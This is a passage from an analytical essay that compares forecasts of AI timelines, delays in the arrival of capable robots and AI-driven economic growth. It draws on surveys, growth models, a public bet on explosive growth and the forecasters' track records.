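How well AI research transfers to the real world could affect even forecasts of digital milestones. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by separating the skill of finding small experiments whose results hold up at large scale from the skill of choosing measurements that reflect real usefulness. He thinks AI will learn the second skill more slowly because the feedback is poor. If both skills improve equally fast in the model, AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks arrives in June 2027. If the second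 improves a sixth as fast as the first, it arrives 20 months later, in February 2029.

The November forecasts are not independent of one another. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest influence on their change of view, and Patel cites the same report near the start of his essay. He also thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for helping to research and write the essay. Cotra, who works at METR, thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post about the report. These forecasters may well be right, but if METR's estimate is too high, most of them would be wrong too.

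### What surveys have asked about robots

The most useful survey here is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records, and 401 members of the public. Respondents judged which of several scenarios would best match the world in 2030, and the scenarios specified what robots could do.

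In the moderate scenario, robots can find their way around homes and do basic tasks. Economists gave this a 47 percent chance on average. In the rapid scenario, which they gave 14 percent, robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people, and AI outperforms every software engineer and runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive. No scenario combined highly capable software with limited robots in 2030, which is the situation a long physical delay would produce.

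The economists' growth forecasts are more surprising than their dates, because even in the rapid scenario the median economist expected only 3.5 percent a year. Their 80 percent range for 2050 ran from 1 to 7 percent. Binder assumes a similar level of automation and calculates that output would double in four to five years, so the disagreement about growth would remain even if robots arrived earlier. To explain their forecasts, the economists cited long lags before past technologies raised productivity, the years needed to build power plants and robotic factories, and the possibility that many people would stop working.

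The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts and forecasters. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected AGI by 2050. The definition of AGI covers only non-physical tasks, and AGI counts as achieved only once more than half of the panel agrees that it has been. The date may therefore partly reflect how long experts expect agreement to take.

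An earlier question put to the panel had a related problem. Members had to predict how the panel would later judge the state of AI, rather than say how likely each outcome was. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. Even the slowest scenario for 2030 included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so anyone who expected less had no suitable answer.

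METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) separated the physical side of AI progress from the software side. Experts and experienced forecasters both thought that a large acceleration in the supply of computing power was unlikely, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up. The median expert gave only a 20.5 percent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, even if AI beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects. The forecasters' median was 18 percent.

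*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. The later survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the median answer was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two questions should have nearly the same answer, but the change in wording added 69 years.

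### The delays on one scale

| Forecast | Made | Counting from | Until | Years | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Superintelligence | Robot economy | About 1 | |
| Denain and Rivière | April 2026 | Robots that can do most manual tasks | 1.5–10 million humanoids a year | 3 | "Clearly achievable" to "plausible" |
| Binder | 2026 | Full automation of industry | First doubling of physical output | 4–5 | |
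| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | 2026 | Prototype with human physical abilities | 100 million to 1 billion affordable robots | 10–20 | |
| Cotra, in Cotra and Lee | 2026 | Date of forecast | Self-sufficient AI | 10 or fewer | Over 50% |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | 2026 | Date of forecast | Self-sufficient AI | 50 | Median; under 10% within 20 years |
| Economists, Forecasting Research Institute | 2025–26 | Date of forecast | Rapid scenario, including robots that do nearly all industrial tasks | 4–5 | 14% |
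| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Date of forecast | AI that can do all white-collar work | About 1 | 35–65% |
| Patel | November 2026 | Date of forecast | AI as good as the best experts in every field | 3–4 or fewer | |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | Panel's eighth round | Date of forecast | AGI, for non-physical work | About 25 | Median |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Date of forecast | Machines better than people at every task | 24 | Median |

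Only the first row starts from anything close to automated research. The estimates by Denain and Rivière and by Binder, and Lee's estimate for mass production, start once capable machines exist. To compare Binder's four to five years with the one year in *AI 2027*, a reader would have to add to Binder's figure the time needed to develop those machines and any delay in adoption.

### Growth forecasts

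Economists usually forecast growth rather than dates. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI would add to yearly growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30.

The smallest forecast of AI's effect on productivity growth, 0.07 percentage points a year, comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumes that AI affects 20 percent of tasks and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. If AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of those tasks, and labour is a little over half of all costs, productivity rises by 0.71 percent over the decade. The arithmetic is sound, but the result is this low because he assumes that companies will automate so few tasks.

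Goldman Sachs's estimate of 1.5 points leaves out outdoor and physical jobs, so it is not evidence about whether robots will be slow to arrive.

The two large estimates come from models in which machines eventually do everything. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18 percent a year if full automation takes 20 years. Epoch AI's GATE model reaches 30 percent by 2035, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect such growth that soon. The model also implies that the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, vastly more than it did, so it is a better guide to what would be worth doing than to what investors will do. (The compendium lists both figures as extra growth, but its summaries describe them as total growth.)

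*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models the automation of cognitive work until 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the substantial scenario, it raises output by 8 percent by 2030, which matches what the median American in the paper's survey expects. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and growth reaches 15 percent a year.

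Growth of 15 percent is therefore possible without robots, at least for a while. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, unlimited cognitive automation raised output by half at an elasticity of 0.5. If that increase took three years, growth would average more than 14 percent a year and then fall back. A short burst of very high growth would not show that physical work had sped up.

Moll and Imas collected several higher predictions from people close to AI companies. In February 2026, Amodei suggested growth of about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 percent a year. But two doublings over the decade would also fit his words and require only 15 percent a year.

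| Forecast | Total yearly growth | Doubling time | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.1% | 34 years | Tasks exposed to AI, few of them physical |
| Median of every group, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* | 2.5% | 28 years | Whatever each respondent expected |
| Goldman Sachs | 3.5% | 20 years | Left out |
| Economists, rapid scenario, Forecasting Research Institute | 3.5% | 20 years | Robots do nearly all of it |
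| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 14–18 years | Slow and partial automation |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 5–7 years | |
| Extreme scenario, Korinek and colleagues | 15% | 5 years | AI automates only cognitive work |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% | 4 years | Machines eventually do all of it |
| GATE model | 30% | 2.6 years | Machines eventually do all of it |

The Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs figures assume that growth without AI would be 2 percent. Moll and Imas say their figure is not a forecast.

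Growth forecasts do not rise steadily with the amount of physical work that machines do. The economists' rapid scenario combines highly capable robots with growth of 3.5 percent, while the extreme scenario from Anthropic's institute has no new robots and growth of 15 percent. The forecasters disagree more about how an economy responds to automation than about what robots will be able to do.

### Moll's bet

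Moll and MacAskill agreed on a public bet in August 2026, and three other people joined. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the side expecting fast growth wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year. Otherwise Moll's side wins.

| Pair | Stake on fast growth | Stake against |
|---|---|---|
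| William MacAskill and Benjamin Moll | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie and Andrew Ho | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen and Andrew Ho | $25,000 | $100,000 |

A rebound after a recession does not count, because the measurement starts from the previous peak. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The stakes rise with consumer prices, and nobody has to set money aside in advance. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

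At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20 percent, so it implies only that MacAskill puts the chance above 20 percent and Moll puts it below. MacAskill's estimate could be 25 percent or 80 percent, and Moll's could be 15 percent or close to zero. The winnings may also be worth less if fast growth is making everyone rich, so a purely selfish person betting on fast growth would want better odds.

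If Moll's side loses, 4 to 5 percent growth will clearly have been the wrong baseline. But the loss would not show that factories had become automatic, since automating cognitive work alone might raise growth enough. The extreme scenario from Anthropic's institute would put growth very close to the bet's threshold, because 15 percent growth in total output means slightly less than 15 percent per person when the population is growing.

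A win for Moll's side would be even weaker evidence about the physical delay. With the values that double output after 4.5 years, Binder's simple formula first gives twelve-month output growth of 15 percent nearly three years after full automation begins. Industry would therefore have to be fully automated by early 2031 to affect the result. Machines could take over all industrial work in 2032, as Binder describes, and MacAskill would still lose. He would also lose if the explosion happened in China, or if the prices of machine-made goods fell so fast that output measured in money hardly changed.

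An older bet includes a physical measure, energy use. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* reports that Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders bet on whether either world output or world energy use would exceed its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in a single year before 2043. A rise in energy use would be visible even if prices fell, and explosive growth in any country would count. This bet is better designed for judging when physical production takes off, although more efficient machines could keep energy use down and the bet may not be settled until 2043.

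### Track records and who answers

Recent forecasts of AI progress in software have mostly been too slow. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 12-hour measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The AI Futures Project made a similar mistake in August, when even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up that the project inferred from METR's report three months later.

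Lee made the opposite error about robots when he published the overoptimistic forecast for Starship's delivery robots. His long forecast for self-sufficient AI may partly correct for that mistake. One company is weak evidence, but Waymo has also expanded slowly.

Sceptics have also been wrong about investment in robots. The State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* acknowledges a failed prediction that investment would fade because the robots had too few uses. Investment roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025. The paper maintains that the doubts about the product were reasonable, and investors may have paid for the possibility of a breakthrough rather than for working robots.

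Forecasts of explosive growth have failed before. Around 2001, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that accelerating technology would soon let the American economy grow safely by more than 3.5 percent a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compared this with average growth from 2002 to 2024, which was a little over 2 percent. Computers improved enormously in those years, so a forecaster could have predicted the technology correctly and still overestimated economic growth.

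The choice of respondents probably affects the answers as much as the evidence does. Moll and Imas suspect that people at AI companies extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has changed nearly everything, to an economy where it has not. Economists may extrapolate too much from a past in which machines always needed people. The Forecasting Research Institute weighted its results to correct for people who did not reply, but it recruited its experts from economics, AI companies, research institutions and think tanks. It did not recruit a group for its knowledge of robots or factories, though people with that knowledge are the most likely to know how long the physical part would take.

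Recent forecasts have been too late for software and too early for useful robots. If those errors continue, the gap between the two will be longer than the dates in these forecasts imply. The errors could also change direction, since nobody has yet tested a robotics forecast in a period when AI systems were doing most of the research on robots.
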